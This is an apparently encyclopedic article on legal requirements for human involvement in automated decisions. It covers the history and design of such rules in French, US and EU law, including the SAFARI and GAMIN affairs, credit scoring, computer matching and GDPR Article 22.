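# Human-in-the-Loop Requirements for Automated Decisions

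## What a human-in-the-loop requirement is

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a legal or policy rule that a person must take part in an automated decision, before or after it takes effect. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that follows directly from the software's output, such as when a bank's program refuses a loan, a ranking tool drops a job application, or a benefits agency's system stops a payment. According to *What is ADM?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, a system can fall under the law even if it uses no artificial intelligence or complex algorithm.

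Human-in-the-loop requirements apply to governments and firms that use automated systems to make decisions about individuals. The organisation that uses such a system is its deployer, which is different from the company that built it. Weapons, aircraft and self-driving cars also involve human oversight, but other bodies of law govern them.

Lawmakers usually require a human for one of three reasons. A person may notice the software's mistakes and so improve the decisions. Having another person look at one's case is a form of respect that a score cannot give. And someone can be held responsible when the result is wrong. All three reasons are open to dispute, and there are others. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine roles for the human, including slowing a process down and preserving somebody's job. They add that lawmakers rarely state which role they intend.

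### Where the phrase comes from

The term "loop" comes from control engineering. In a closed-loop system, as Jones explains in *The Ironies of Automation Law* (2015), a device monitors the output and feeds it back to the controller, which adjusts. A thermostat works this way. Engineers who studied pilots treated the human as part of the loop, and McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, described a closed loop made up of a machine and "an actively participating human operator".

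In "Man in the Loop", a NASA contractor's report in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, Smith (1967) recalled that early aircraft were unstable unless the pilot kept correcting them. Autopilots then took over the steadying, and the pilot became a manager of systems. Smith wrote that a pilot in command of an automatic system needs enough information to judge it and adequate means to interrupt it, and must follow what it is doing to be able to take over. Much of the later law on human review of decisions imposes essentially the same requirements.

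The phrase has since picked up other meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces three meanings to different fields. In aviation, the human in the loop is a user who must prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it is a person who must authorise consequential acts. In machine learning, it is a person whose feedback trains the model. Rules about loans and benefits draw on the first two meanings.

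Human-in-the-loop requirements for automated decisions fit the metaphor of a feedback loop only loosely. A pilot who overcorrects sees the horizon tilt, but a loan officer who confirms a wrong refusal usually doesn't learn of the mistake, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

### Deciding, monitoring and reviewing on request

People often distinguish a human "in" the loop from one "on" it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) suggest asking what happens if the human does nothing. The human is in the loop if no decision goes out until they act, and on the loop if the process runs by itself but they can divert it.

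The difference between a gate and a switch can be as small as a default setting. If a bank's refusal letters wait in a queue until an employee releases them, the employee is a gate and, according to Baum and Laux, remains one no matter how routine the releases become. If the letters instead go out at five o'clock unless the employee pulls one, the employee is a switch, and on a busy afternoon every applicant may get a letter that nobody has read.

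Someone who monitors a system may watch its decisions live, in time to correct an individual case, or read the logs once a week, when they can only change what the system does next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "over the loop", for people who set objectives and review aggregate performance. It also compares the three forms of oversight: approving every case gives the strongest control but is the slowest, live monitoring is faster but depends on vigilance that fades, and aggregate review can handle any volume but detects harm to individuals late.

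Human review on request fits this scheme badly. The software's decision takes effect, and a human reviewer reconsiders it only if the affected person asks. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, put such a reviewer "out of the loop", whereas Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop. The legal term "human-in-the-loop requirement" covers deciding, monitoring and reviewing on request, so an applicant can learn very little from the term alone about what will happen to a disputed case.

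### Four choices in every rule

Whoever drafts a human-in-the-loop requirement must decide what triggers it, what the human must be able to do, when the human acts, and who must prove that the human took part.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A decision is solely automated if no human had real influence on the outcome. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (draft guidance, March 2026) gives borderline examples under the British version of the law. A business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts has made the decision itself, and the software only applies it. A video service's recommendations are solely automated but rarely affect people enough to count. The automatic refusal of an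 online credit application does count. Many such decisions use profiling, which means inferring a person's traits or likely behaviour from data and treating the person accordingly.

A drafter can instead tie the duty to the type of use. The European Commission's February 2020 White Paper on artificial intelligence proposed requirements, including human oversight, for "high-risk" applications. It would identify these by sector and use, and would always include recruitment. A duty that applies only to solely automated decisions no longer applies once a human takes part, which gives the deployer a reason to add minimal human involvement. Deployers can't avoid a duty based on a list of risky uses this way, but it doesn't cover risky uses that the drafters left off the list.

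Human-in-the-loop requirements usually call for meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. The ICO expects the reviewer in every case, not just in occasional spot checks, to have discretion to alter the decision, understand the system's limitations and take the relevant data into account. Its list omits time, but the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, includes a maximum workload per shift in its self-assessment tool, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist also includes override buttons within easy reach and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

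Nominal review is a human step that exists on paper but has no real influence on the outcome. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* uses the terms "token gesture" and "rubber stamp" for this. The reviewer may lack the power to change the decision, or may have only forty seconds per file.

Better working conditions do not eliminate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Jones describes it as misplaced deference and trust that build up in people who work with a well-functioning system, so a machine's good record makes the problem worse. An employee with full authority and plenty of time can still look at a low credit score, skim past the bank statement that contradicts it, and confirm the refusal. As Baum and Laux note, the employee's value as an independent check often depends on whether they formed a view of the file before seeing the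 score. Some reviewers err the other way and reject the machine's suggestions on principle. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, calls this aversion bias in *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024). Measuring how strong these tendencies are among real reviewers requires experiments and field studies.

One measure of human review is the override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change or reject. A rate near zero is ambiguous because the software may be accurate, the reviewers may be deferring to it, or they may lack the power to override it. A high rate is more informative. The EDPS considers a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly unfit for use until it is fixed.

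**When the human acts.** The European Commission described four possibilities in the White Paper. A human can validate the output before it takes effect, as with a refusal of social security benefits, or review it afterwards, as with a refused credit card. A human can also monitor the system in operation and stop it, or designers can build in limits beforehand, such as making a driverless car halt in poor visibility. The ICO does not accept design work as meaningful involvement in a decision, because it is finished before the system assesses anyone. Reviewing every decision before it takes effect takes staff time even on the many cases the software got right. Reviewing decisions afterwards, only when someone objects, takes less time, but the person lives with the decision in the meantime.

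Article 5(2) of the GDPR requires the organisation responsible for the data to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the law's principles. Lazcoz and de Hert treat this duty as the better foundation for human intervention, and they note that people have no individual right to be told about the human in the loop. If a rule leaves the burden of proof with the applicant, she has to show, from outside the organisation, that nobody there read her file. For this reason, the ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, and the EDPS suggests logging all overrides and auditing a fixed sample of decisions, such as a tenth.

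### One refused loan, four rules

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan. The bank's software finds an unpaid debt in her credit file, gives her a low score and refuses her application. But she repaid the debt two years ago, and the file is out of date. A legislature could deal with cases like hers in at least four ways.

| Design | What triggers it | When the human acts | What the human can do | What the bank must prove |
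|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated refusal | A refusal with significant effects | Before the refusal | Change the outcome | That a person had real influence |
| Prior approval | Every proposed refusal | Before the refusal | Approve or reject it | That an employee approved it |
| Review on request | The applicant's request | After the refusal | Reconsider and reverse it | That it offered and carried out the review |
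| Monitoring | Use of the system | During operation or later | Correct or suspend the system | That it kept and examined its records |

Under a ban, the bank may let the software grant loans by itself but may not let it refuse them. If no employee had real influence on the refusal, it is unlawful. The woman then has a legal claim, which is strong if the bank has no record of anyone's involvement, but she does not get a hearing. A bank that put a competent employee on her file has obeyed the ban, even if that employee turned her down over the same stale debt. She cannot tell from the letter whether an employee had real influence on the decision.

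Prior approval means that a person looks at the applicant's case before any harm occurs, without her having to ask. This matters for applicants who would never complain. But the employee sees the same information the software used, and can't tell that the debt is wrong unless something else in the file contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also warns that approval of each case degrades into rubber-stamping when cases come quickly. And if the rule requires a signature but not meaningful involvement, the bank can comply by having an employee sign without reviewing the case.

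When review happens only on request, the refusal takes effect at once and the woman has to challenge it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says a British lender would have to explain the decision in her case, which for a loan might mean telling her what data the software processed, the period the data covered and the risk factors the software identified. She could then send proof of repayment to a reviewer with authority to change the result. The lender would have one month to act on her request, or up to three if the matter was complex. Of the four designs, only this one reliably brings in new facts, which can correct an error such as an outdated debt. But she has to know that she can ask for a review, understand the explanation and find the document, and by then the flat or car she wanted the money for may have gone to someone else.

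On 5 February 2026, British law moved from a ban on automated decisions towards review on request, as Erskine-Fox reports in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy in *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

Monitoring does the least for an individual applicant who has been refused a loan. Employees check error rates and samples of decisions, so her refusal stands unless her file is in a sample and the bank chooses to reopen it. But they can find patterns that nobody handling a single file would see, for example that one credit agency takes months to record repayments and that thousands of refusals are based on debts that no longer exist. The bank can then correct the data feed or suspend the software, and her next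 application will go better. A legislature can also combine designs. It could require monitoring of every lending system, give each refused applicant a right to review, and reserve prior approval for loans above a certain sum.

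## France and the United States in the 1970s

In the early 1970s the French and American governments were moving paper files onto computers, and people in both countries feared that a single identity number would let officials combine all the government's records on a person. France responded with a law that, among other things, restricted what computers could decide. The United States passed laws on the accuracy and confidentiality of records, and in consumer credit it let statistical systems use an applicant's age in ways that it forbade to loan officers.

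### SAFARI and the Tricot commission

On 21 March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* ran an article by Philippe Boucher under a headline that translates as "Safari, or the hunt for the French". SAFARI, a project of the national statistics institute (INSEE), would have computerized the institute's population register and let government departments use each person's registration number to link their separate files. Boucher added that the Interior Ministry was installing its own powerful computer, at a time when the police held some 100 million index cards in 400 files.

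Within days, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer required his own approval for any new link between ministries' files. In November the government appointed a commission on computing and liberties. Bernard Chenot, vice-president of the Conseil d'État (France's highest administrative court), chaired it, but it is usually called the Tricot commission, after its general rapporteur, Bernard Tricot. Its 1975 report proposed a law and an independent authority to enforce it. The report was not hostile to computers, and Hoffsaes noted in *Le système GAMIN* (1982) that it even suggested rethinking the legal basis of medical secrecy, because medical information has to circulate in the patient's own interest.

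The identity number came up again in 1981, when the finance ministry sent the new authority, the CNIL, a draft decree on the same register, which by then covered about 50 million people. In the draft, the ministry referred to a "national identity number" and claimed that the public keenly wanted one number for all its dealings with officials. According to the CNIL's *2eme rapport d'activité* (1982), this was still to be proved, and the ministry had plainly forgotten the uproar over SAFARI. The CNIL accepted the register but rejected a single identifier.

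### The rule of 1978

The Senate adopted the final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), on 21 December 1977, and it became law on 6 January 1978. Article 1 declares that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or liberties. Article 2 contains the rule on decisions, in two parts:

- No court decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour may have as its basis an automated processing of information that defines the profile or personality of the person concerned.
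- No administrative or private decision that involves an assessment of human behaviour may have such processing as its *sole* basis.

The French wording differs by one word: court decisions could not have a computed personality profile as a *fondement* (basis), while administrative and private decisions could not have one as their *seul fondement* (sole basis). A judge sentencing a burglar therefore could not use such a profile at all, but a welfare office or a bank could, as long as it also considered something else.

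Both parts applied only to decisions that assessed behaviour, so a pension office could calculate a payment from years of contributions entirely by computer. The processing also had to produce a profile. A credit score based on someone's repayment history would seem to qualify, but a check that an applicant is over eighteen would not. Within those limits, the ban had no exceptions, so a bank couldn't avoid it by getting the customer's consent or putting a clause in the loan contract.

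Although Article 2 is a founding text of human-in-the-loop law, it never mentions a human decision-maker. It prohibits using a profile as the only ground for a decision, but does not specify what the other ground must be, who must supply it or how much weight it must carry. This leaves unclear whether a clerk's glance at the file would be enough.

Article 3 of the law gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were invoked against them. Article 36 let people demand the correction of wrong or outdated data. In a dispute, the organisation holding the file had to prove the data was accurate, unless the person had supplied it or agreed to its being supplied. These two articles were probably more useful than the ban to an applicant refused a loan over a debt she had already repaid.

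Enforcement differed sharply between the public and private sectors. A public body needed a reasoned opinion from the CNIL before it could run a system on personal data, and this could involve a long inquiry. The government could override an unfavourable opinion only by a decree approved by the Conseil d'État. A private company could start once it had filed a declaration and received a receipt, which was usually all a bank needed for a scoring system. In the twelve months to September 1981, the CNIL received 16,812 declarations, 13,718 of them from the private sector. About 14,900 of the total just referred to one of its standard templates. The CNIL issued about 90 opinions in roughly the same period.

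### GAMIN

One of those inquiries, into a Health Ministry system called GAMIN, was an early test of Article 2. GAMIN picked out infants who might need extra medical or social attention. An act of July 1970 had made medical examinations compulsory for small children and tied family allowances to the health certificates. Doctors filled these in at the eighth day, the ninth month and the twenty-fourth month. One part of each certificate, which listed medical details and the parents' occupations and nationality, went to the local maternal and child health service. From 1973 the ministry had these parts entered into a computer. By 1981 the system ran in 34 *départements*, home to 60 per cent of the country's young children.

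The software compared each certificate with criteria drawn from some 170 medical and social risk factors. If a child matched, it printed a "priority child" sheet with the reasons, which could be a medical finding, a parent's occupation or both. According to Hoffsaes, health service staff could then send a social worker to the home, contact the family's doctor, or decide that no action was needed or that action would be useful but nobody was free to take it. In every case, they had to send back a form reporting their decision.

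Social workers were the first to fight GAMIN. In late 1974, nearly all of those in Paris and the Val-de-Marne stopped answering the sheets. *GAMIN... à risques!*, a pamphlet published by the trade union CFDT in 1976, spread the campaign to other areas, and councils in Loire-Atlantique, Morbihan and Haute-Garonne later refused to pay for the system. Many doctors resisted more quietly by leaving out of the certificates anything that might hurt the child if it got out. This made the data worse, as did missing forms. More than 90 per cent of birth certificates arrived, but far fewer of the later ones did. When critics attacked the criteria as rigid, the ministry let each *département* write its own, but the local lists were very similar to the original.

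In its opinion of 16 June 1981, the CNIL accepted that the printed sheet could count as a "profile" under Article 2, but found no breach because the sheet was only one element in a doctor's decision. The CNIL's account of the opinion gives no test for how closely doctors had to look, or how often they had to disagree with the computer, for their part in the decision to count as real.

The system still failed under Articles 1 and 3. The CNIL objected to the automated preselection of children, which relied on a model that many practitioners thought uncertain. Some criteria recorded facts, others reflected the opinion of the doctor who filled in the form, and the system created others by combining these. Doctors completed the certificates unevenly. Processing was so slow that health teams sometimes had to decide about a child before the sheet arrived. The CNIL therefore gave an unfavourable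 opinion on GAMIN's main purpose, approved its use for anonymous statistics, and gave the ministry until June 1982 to change it.

The doctor became involved after the computer had sorted the children. A doctor could prevent an unnecessary home visit, but a service that worked mainly from the sheets would miss a sick child for whom the computer had printed nothing. Article 2 did not cover this problem because it dealt with the basis of a decision, and nobody had made a decision about the unflagged child. The same gap exists in any system where software chooses which files a human will see.

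The opinion reflected politics as well as legal reasoning. Hoffsaes, who interviewed GAMIN's designers and its opponents, reported that the commission had long been split between banning the system and attaching conditions to it. The opinion came just after the left's election victory, when a new minister had barely arrived. The CNIL had also been criticized for being lenient with the Interior Ministry over identity cards, and the Health Ministry was a much easier opponent. By then the Health Ministry had spent a little over ten million francs on GAMIN.

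### From a ban to a right of appeal

Parliament rewrote the law in 2004 to carry out a 1995 EU directive. The rule on decisions moved to Article 10 in the consolidated version of the Journal officiel's *Loi relative à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1978). Courts still could not base a decision about someone's behaviour on a computed personality profile. For everyone else, the rule now covered decisions with legal effects, but with a large exception, since a decision about a contract no longer counted as solely automated if the person had had the chance to comment.

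The rule still had some force against the state. In 2017 the CNIL acted against Admission Post-Bac, the national system that assigned university places to school-leavers. For oversubscribed courses that could not select students on merit, the software ranked applicants by where they lived, their order of preference and their family situation, and then drew lots. The CNIL formally ordered the ministry to stop making such decisions by software alone. A human could have overruled the lottery for an applicant with an unusual reason to need the place, but it isn't obvious what else a human could have added.

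Meanwhile, France had started to build a different kind of protection with the Digital Republic Act of 2016, which relies mainly on transparency. According to Vie publique, the government's public information service, the Act's duties apply whenever an administration uses an algorithm to make or help make an individual decision, whether or not the system processes personal data. The administration must tell people that it used an algorithm and, if they ask, explain the rules. A minister's written answer published by the Assemblée nationale compared this with the older rule, which required human intervention to be real and not merely formal.

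In 2018, as part of adapting French law to the GDPR, the government proposed letting administrations make individual decisions by algorithm alone. A document of the Assemblée nationale listed the safeguards: notice that an algorithm had decided, an explanation on request, a ban on using sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health, and the ordinary right of appeal. Paula Forteza, who steered the bill through the Assembly, strengthened the duty to explain. Her *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018), from January, required administrations to control their algorithms well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the software had handled their case. The Senate then tried to replace individual explanations with general information about changes to the rules. Forteza's *Amendement n° CL81* (2018) removed the Senate's change on the grounds that general information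 does not suit a decision about one person.

A group of senators, Bruno Retailleau among them, took the law to the Constitutional Council in May. They argued that officials would be giving up their power to judge individual situations, and that nobody could state in advance the rules of an algorithm that rewrites itself. The Council upheld the provision in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). The law, it reasoned, only lets software apply rules and criteria that the administration has set beforehand. The Council relied on these conditions:

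- The decision must state explicitly that it rests on an algorithm, and the administration must give the person its main characteristics on request. If it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, such as one that concerns national defence or the detection of offences, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not settle the appeal by algorithm alone. In a later lawsuit, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
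- The system may not process sensitive data.
- The administration must keep control of the system and its changes. An algorithm that can revise its own rules without the administration's control and approval may not be the sole basis of a decision.

For public offices, France replaced human involvement before the decision with human review on appeal, eight years before British law made a similar change more widely. The last condition is the most demanding because it keeps self-revising machine learning out of fully automated decisions. But it applies only when the algorithm decides alone. An agency may still use a model it can't explain if an official takes part in each decision, and a hurried official's signature may look like taking part. The transparency duties still apply in that case and offer some protection. Even so, the riskiest systems are the ones that most need a human to make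 them lawful, and the law relies a good deal on that human taking a real part in the decision.

### American rules on records and credit

In 1972, before *Le Monde* reported on SAFARI, Elliot Richardson, the US secretary of health, education and welfare, set up the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, appeared in 1973. The foreword warned that some uses of computers might turn out to have been "oversimplified solutions to complex problems" with disadvantaged citizens as their victims. The committee opposed a universal identity number, as the French later did, because it would make files easier to link.

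The 1973 US government report *Records, Computers, and the Rights of Citizens* proposed a "code of fair information practice" with five principles. There should be no secret record systems. People should be able to find out what is in their record and how an organisation uses it, prevent information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent, and correct mistakes. Organisations that keep records should ensure that the data are reliable for their intended use and guard against misuse. None of these principles requires a person to take part in a decision. Congress put much of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which requires federal agencies to keep the records they use for decisions about individuals accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair. On this view, whether a person or a machine uses the record matters less if the record is accurate.

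In lending, Congress went further and came close to favoring automated decisions over human ones. It passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status, and in 1976 extended it to race, age and other grounds. Loan officers' discretion was a large part of the problem. Many had discounted a wife's earnings, assuming she would soon have children and leave work.

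Age posed a difficulty because it helps predict repayment. The 1976 amendments let a lender use age as a factor in a credit-scoring system if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under the Federal Reserve's Regulation B, a system met this standard if the lender derived it from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, built it to serve the lender's legitimate business interests, validated it by accepted statistical methods, and revalidated it periodically. Any other way of evaluating applicants was a "judgmental system", in which the lender could consider age only to settle a specific point about creditworthiness, such as whether a borrower's income would continue after retirement.

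In the United States, a validated scorecard could give a 25-year-old fewer points than a 45-year-old, but a loan officer who marked the same applicant down for being young broke the law. Neither could count age against anyone aged 62 or over. The advantage was limited, because lenders did not have to use a scoring system and could not consider race or sex under either method. Still, the American law gave more freedom to the method whose reliability a regulator could test, whereas the French legislature had prohibited decisions based solely on a computed profile.

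Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an American lender that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell them which agency supplied it, and the agency has to reinvestigate any entry they dispute. Regulation B entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal, and a lender can't just say that they failed to reach the qualifying score. An American with a stale debt on file could therefore discover the error and have it removed, much as a French applicant could under Articles 3 and 36. However, the American could not insist that someone at the bank look at the application again.

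### The Computer Matching Act

In 1977 the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare began Project Match, which used computers to compare lists of welfare recipients with the federal payroll and find people who were drawing a salary and benefits at once. Other agencies soon ran similar comparisons against bank accounts, wage records and each other's files.

A match means only that two records seem to refer to the same person and look wrong together. The records may belong to two people with similar names. The salary may have ended before the benefits began, or the money in the account may be a burial fund that doesn't count under the programme's rules. If the agency stops payment because of the match alone, a family can go without rent money while it sorts out the mistake.

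Congress regulated computer matching in the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*, which amended the Privacy Act. Agencies need a written agreement before they match records, and a Data Integrity Board of senior officials in each agency has to approve it. Most important for individuals, an agency may not suspend, reduce, end or finally deny a person's benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, sent the person a notice of its findings, and given them time to contest those findings.

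By definition, verification requires the agency to investigate and confirm the specific facts it intends to rely on, including, where relevant, the amount of the income or asset, whether the person could actually use it, and the period in which they had it. Each check addresses a familiar way a match can mislead. For example, checking whether a grandmother could use the money in an account under her name would reveal that it was her grandson's college money.

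In 1990 Congress allowed a Data Integrity Board to waive verification for data that consist only of a person's identity and the benefits another agency paid them, if there is high confidence that the data are accurate. The Social Security Administration told its field offices to verify all matched data and give advance notice before any adverse action, unless the board had decided otherwise (SSA 1997). The statute is still in force, and the Congressional Research Service's *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (2022) describes it as the framework under which agencies may match records for certain purposes.

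Like Article 2 of the French law, the 1988 Act does not expressly require a human decision-maker. In 1988, independent verification would in practice have meant a caseworker telephoning an employer or writing to a bank. An agency today could try to verify one database against another, and whether that counts would depend on how independent the second source was. But the Act is much more exact than the French rule about the work required. An official who glanced at a profile and agreed with it had arguably supplied the second basis for a decision that the French rule required, but doing the same with a match would not meet the Act's requirement for verification.

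### Two traditions?

The best-known explanation of why European and American law diverged is Meg Leta Jones's *The right to a human in the loop* (2017), which argues that each legal culture built its own idea of automated data processing. In Jones's account, European law gave people a right to a human in the loop to protect their dignity, while American law encouraged full automation to establish and even "celebrate the fairness and objectivity of computers".

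The credit rules are strong evidence for the American half. Congress distrusted loan officers but trusted statistics if the lender could show that they worked. The same preference appears in disability law. In 1978 the Social Security Administration introduced a table that uses a claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity to determine whether they are disabled. Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, challenged it, and in *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983) the Supreme Court upheld the table, partly because it made decisions more uniform. An administrative law judge still heard the claimant, but used the table to decide whether suitable jobs existed in the economy.

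The 1988 Act is harder to fit into Jones's account. Congress decided that a fully automated comparison of records was not reliable enough to act on and required somebody to investigate first. Its reason had little to do with the French concern for human identity. Matches were often wrong, and an error about a poor family's income does serious harm. Jones could fairly reply that a law about accuracy is still typically American, but then the same concern led Congress toward automation in one case and away from it in another. Congress would not have required verification if Americans had simply regarded computers as objective.

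American hearing rights fit the thesis even less well. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state may not cut off welfare payments until the recipient has had a chance to appear in person before an impartial decision-maker, present evidence and question adverse witnesses. The decision-maker must give reasons and rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing. The case did not involve computers, but an agency bound by it could hardly let a computer stop payments on its own. The Court was also concerned with more than accuracy. Justice Brennan's opinion invoked the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons within its borders", language that would fit in a European judgment.

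The Court retreated somewhat six years later in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), when it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. It said courts should weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Court thought disability cases depended largely on medical reports, so an early hearing would prevent fewer mistakes than in welfare cases. This reasoning treats a hearing as a way to reach the correct decision, which is much closer to the tradition that Jones describes.

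*Califano v. Yamasaki* (1979) is the most difficult case to reconcile with a sharp contrast between France and the United States. The Social Security Administration had overpaid some pensioners and was recovering the money from their later cheques. The Court held that a review on paper was enough for pensioners who thought the agency had miscalculated the debt. But the agency could also forgive a debt if the pensioner was not at fault and recovery would be unfair, and the Court required an oral hearing for that decision. Fault depends on factors such as good faith and mental condition, and the justices did not see how anyone could assess these without "personal contact between the recipient and the person who decides his case". A year and a half earlier, the French Parliament had written its rule for decisions that involve an assessment of human behaviour. Parliament and the Court started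 from quite different places but drew very nearly the same line between arithmetic and judgements about a person.

Jones's earlier work on automation law also describes American rules that require a human. Nevada bans photographic traffic enforcement unless an officer holds the camera or it is installed in a police vehicle or building. Federal rules let a campaign volunteer dial a voter's mobile phone by hand but require the voter's prior consent for an automated call. She thought little of either kind of fix. She also had doubts about the European right, because an applicant who can opt out of the system used for everyone else may simply regain the favourable treatment that officials used to give people like him.

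Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found American law moving towards such a right, above all in criminal justice. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a judge may consider a defendant's computed risk score at sentencing but may not let it determine the sentence. French administrators were under roughly the same rule from 1978 until the reform of 2018. French judges, who are under a stricter rule, could not have used the score at all.

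The French half of the thesis also needs some qualification. The SAFARI affair and Article 1's reference to human identity support Jones. But most of the CNIL's detailed complaints in the GAMIN opinion were about a doubtful model and bad data, and an American statistician could have made them. Since 2018, French benefits offices have also been allowed to let software decide alone if they can explain the software and a person hears the appeal.

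The remaining contrast between the two countries is mainly in how they treated public and private decisions. The American right to a hearing comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds governments but not banks or employers. The 1988 Act covers federal benefits and other adverse action by agencies. France's Article 2 applied to private decisions from the start, although the CNIL had little capacity to check them. In 1980, an American whose welfare payments were about to stop could demand to see a person first. If a lender had used a scorecard to reject her, she could get the reasons in writing and have her credit file corrected, but no law obliged anyone at the lender to reconsider.

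## The European right against solely automated decisions

*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reports that fewer than a handful of countries, including Spain and Portugal, adopted anything similar to the French rule of 1978 before 1995. That year, the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive. A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve but leaves the wording to them, so Article 15 required every member state to give people a right against certain automated decisions. In 2018 the GDPR, which applies directly throughout the EU, replaced the directive, and Article 22 replaced Article 15.

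For most of that time, lawyers argued over the rule with little guidance from judges. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, got its first chance to interpret Article 22 only in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) noted. Some basic questions were still open then, including whether a person had to object before the rule protected them.

### The Commission's two fears

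The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its first proposal for the directive in September 1990. It worried about powerful institutions that held extensive profiles of individuals. Making decisions on the basis of someone's "data shadow" alone, it wrote, "deprives the individual of the capacity to influence decision-making processes". For example, if a bank judges a loan applicant only by her credit file, she has no chance to explain that she repaid a debt the file still lists as unpaid.

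The second fear, which the Commission added in its amended proposal of October 1992, was that an official might give too much weight to the results of sophisticated software, because of their "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. This is a fair description of automation bias. The Commission said it might become a major problem in future. Djeffal (2020) observes in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* that this amounts to admitting it was not yet one.

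These fears call for different remedies. Someone shut out of a decision needs a chance to speak. The Council of Europe, a larger organisation than the EU, later included such a rule in its modernised data protection convention of 2018, which protects people from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration". An official who trusts the machine too much needs time, training and some reason to disagree with it. A rule that applies only when no human takes part is poorly suited to this second problem, because the deferential official is a human taking part. Much of the later argument over the word "solely" comes from this mismatch.

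The text changed a good deal before adoption. The 1990 draft was close to a translation of the French article and covered decisions that assessed a person's conduct. The 1992 draft covered only decisions "adversely affecting" someone. Djeffal reports that the member states' governments disagreed about whether to have such a rule.

### Article 15 and its four conditions

The final Article 15 gave every person a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Bygrave broke the definition of these decisions into four conditions, all of which had to hold:

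1. There is a decision.
2. It has legal effects for the person or significantly affects them.
3. It rests solely on automated data processing.
4. The purpose of the processing is to evaluate "certain personal aspects" of the person, such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The directive did not define a decision. Bygrave took the term to mean adopting a stance towards a person and being likely to act on it. An organisation could not escape the rule by calling the output a plan or advice. Software could also make a decision without a human operator, for instance when a website changed its advertisements based on the cookies on a visitor's computer.

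The Commission thought that advertising by mailing a brochure to people chosen by computer did not significantly affect them. Bygrave mostly agreed but saw exceptions, such as a website that charged some visitors more or hid an offer from them. A decision could also significantly affect people without changing their situation, as when a firm gives its job applicants a computerised psychological test and then hires none of them. Bygrave even suggested that the insult of being judged by a machine might sometimes be enough, provided that a considerable number of other people would find the complaint reasonable.

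The condition about personal aspects excluded simple arithmetic, such as a cash machine refusing a withdrawal because the account is empty. A program that refuses credit after analysing a customer's payment history met the condition because it evaluates the customer's character. Pension decisions based on income and assets were harder to classify. A 1997 Norwegian government report put them outside the rule, but Bygrave thought there were solid grounds for including them, since income and assets together form a rudimentary profile.

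"Solely" was the hardest word to interpret. Read strictly, it would make the rule useless, because people write the programs and so no decision is made entirely by a machine. Bygrave therefore proposed a relative reading, under which a decision is solely automated if a person "fails to actively exercise any real influence on the outcome". A refusal may carry a manager's name and still qualify if a computer produced it and nobody actively assessed the result before it became official. The Commission's 1992 commentary supports this reading. The Commission explained that data processing could aid a decision, but that "human judgement must have its place", and that an employer should not reject a job-seeker purely on the results of a computerised psychological test. On this reading, Article 15 does cover officials who abdicate responsibility, at least in the extreme case where they do nothing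 but sign.

There were two main exceptions. National law could authorise automated decisions if it also protected the person's legitimate interests. An organisation could also make them when entering into or performing a contract, if it either granted the person's request or took "suitable measures" to protect them, such as letting them give their point of view. In 1992 the Commission had explained how this might work for loans. A bank could approve a loan based on a score alone, but if the score was bad, it might postpone its final answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

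The final text required much less than a human review. A bank could probably comply by inviting the applicant with the stale debt to comment. Bygrave argued that the people responsible for the decision would have to consider her comments, and do so before the decision became final, but had to infer both requirements from the article's purpose.

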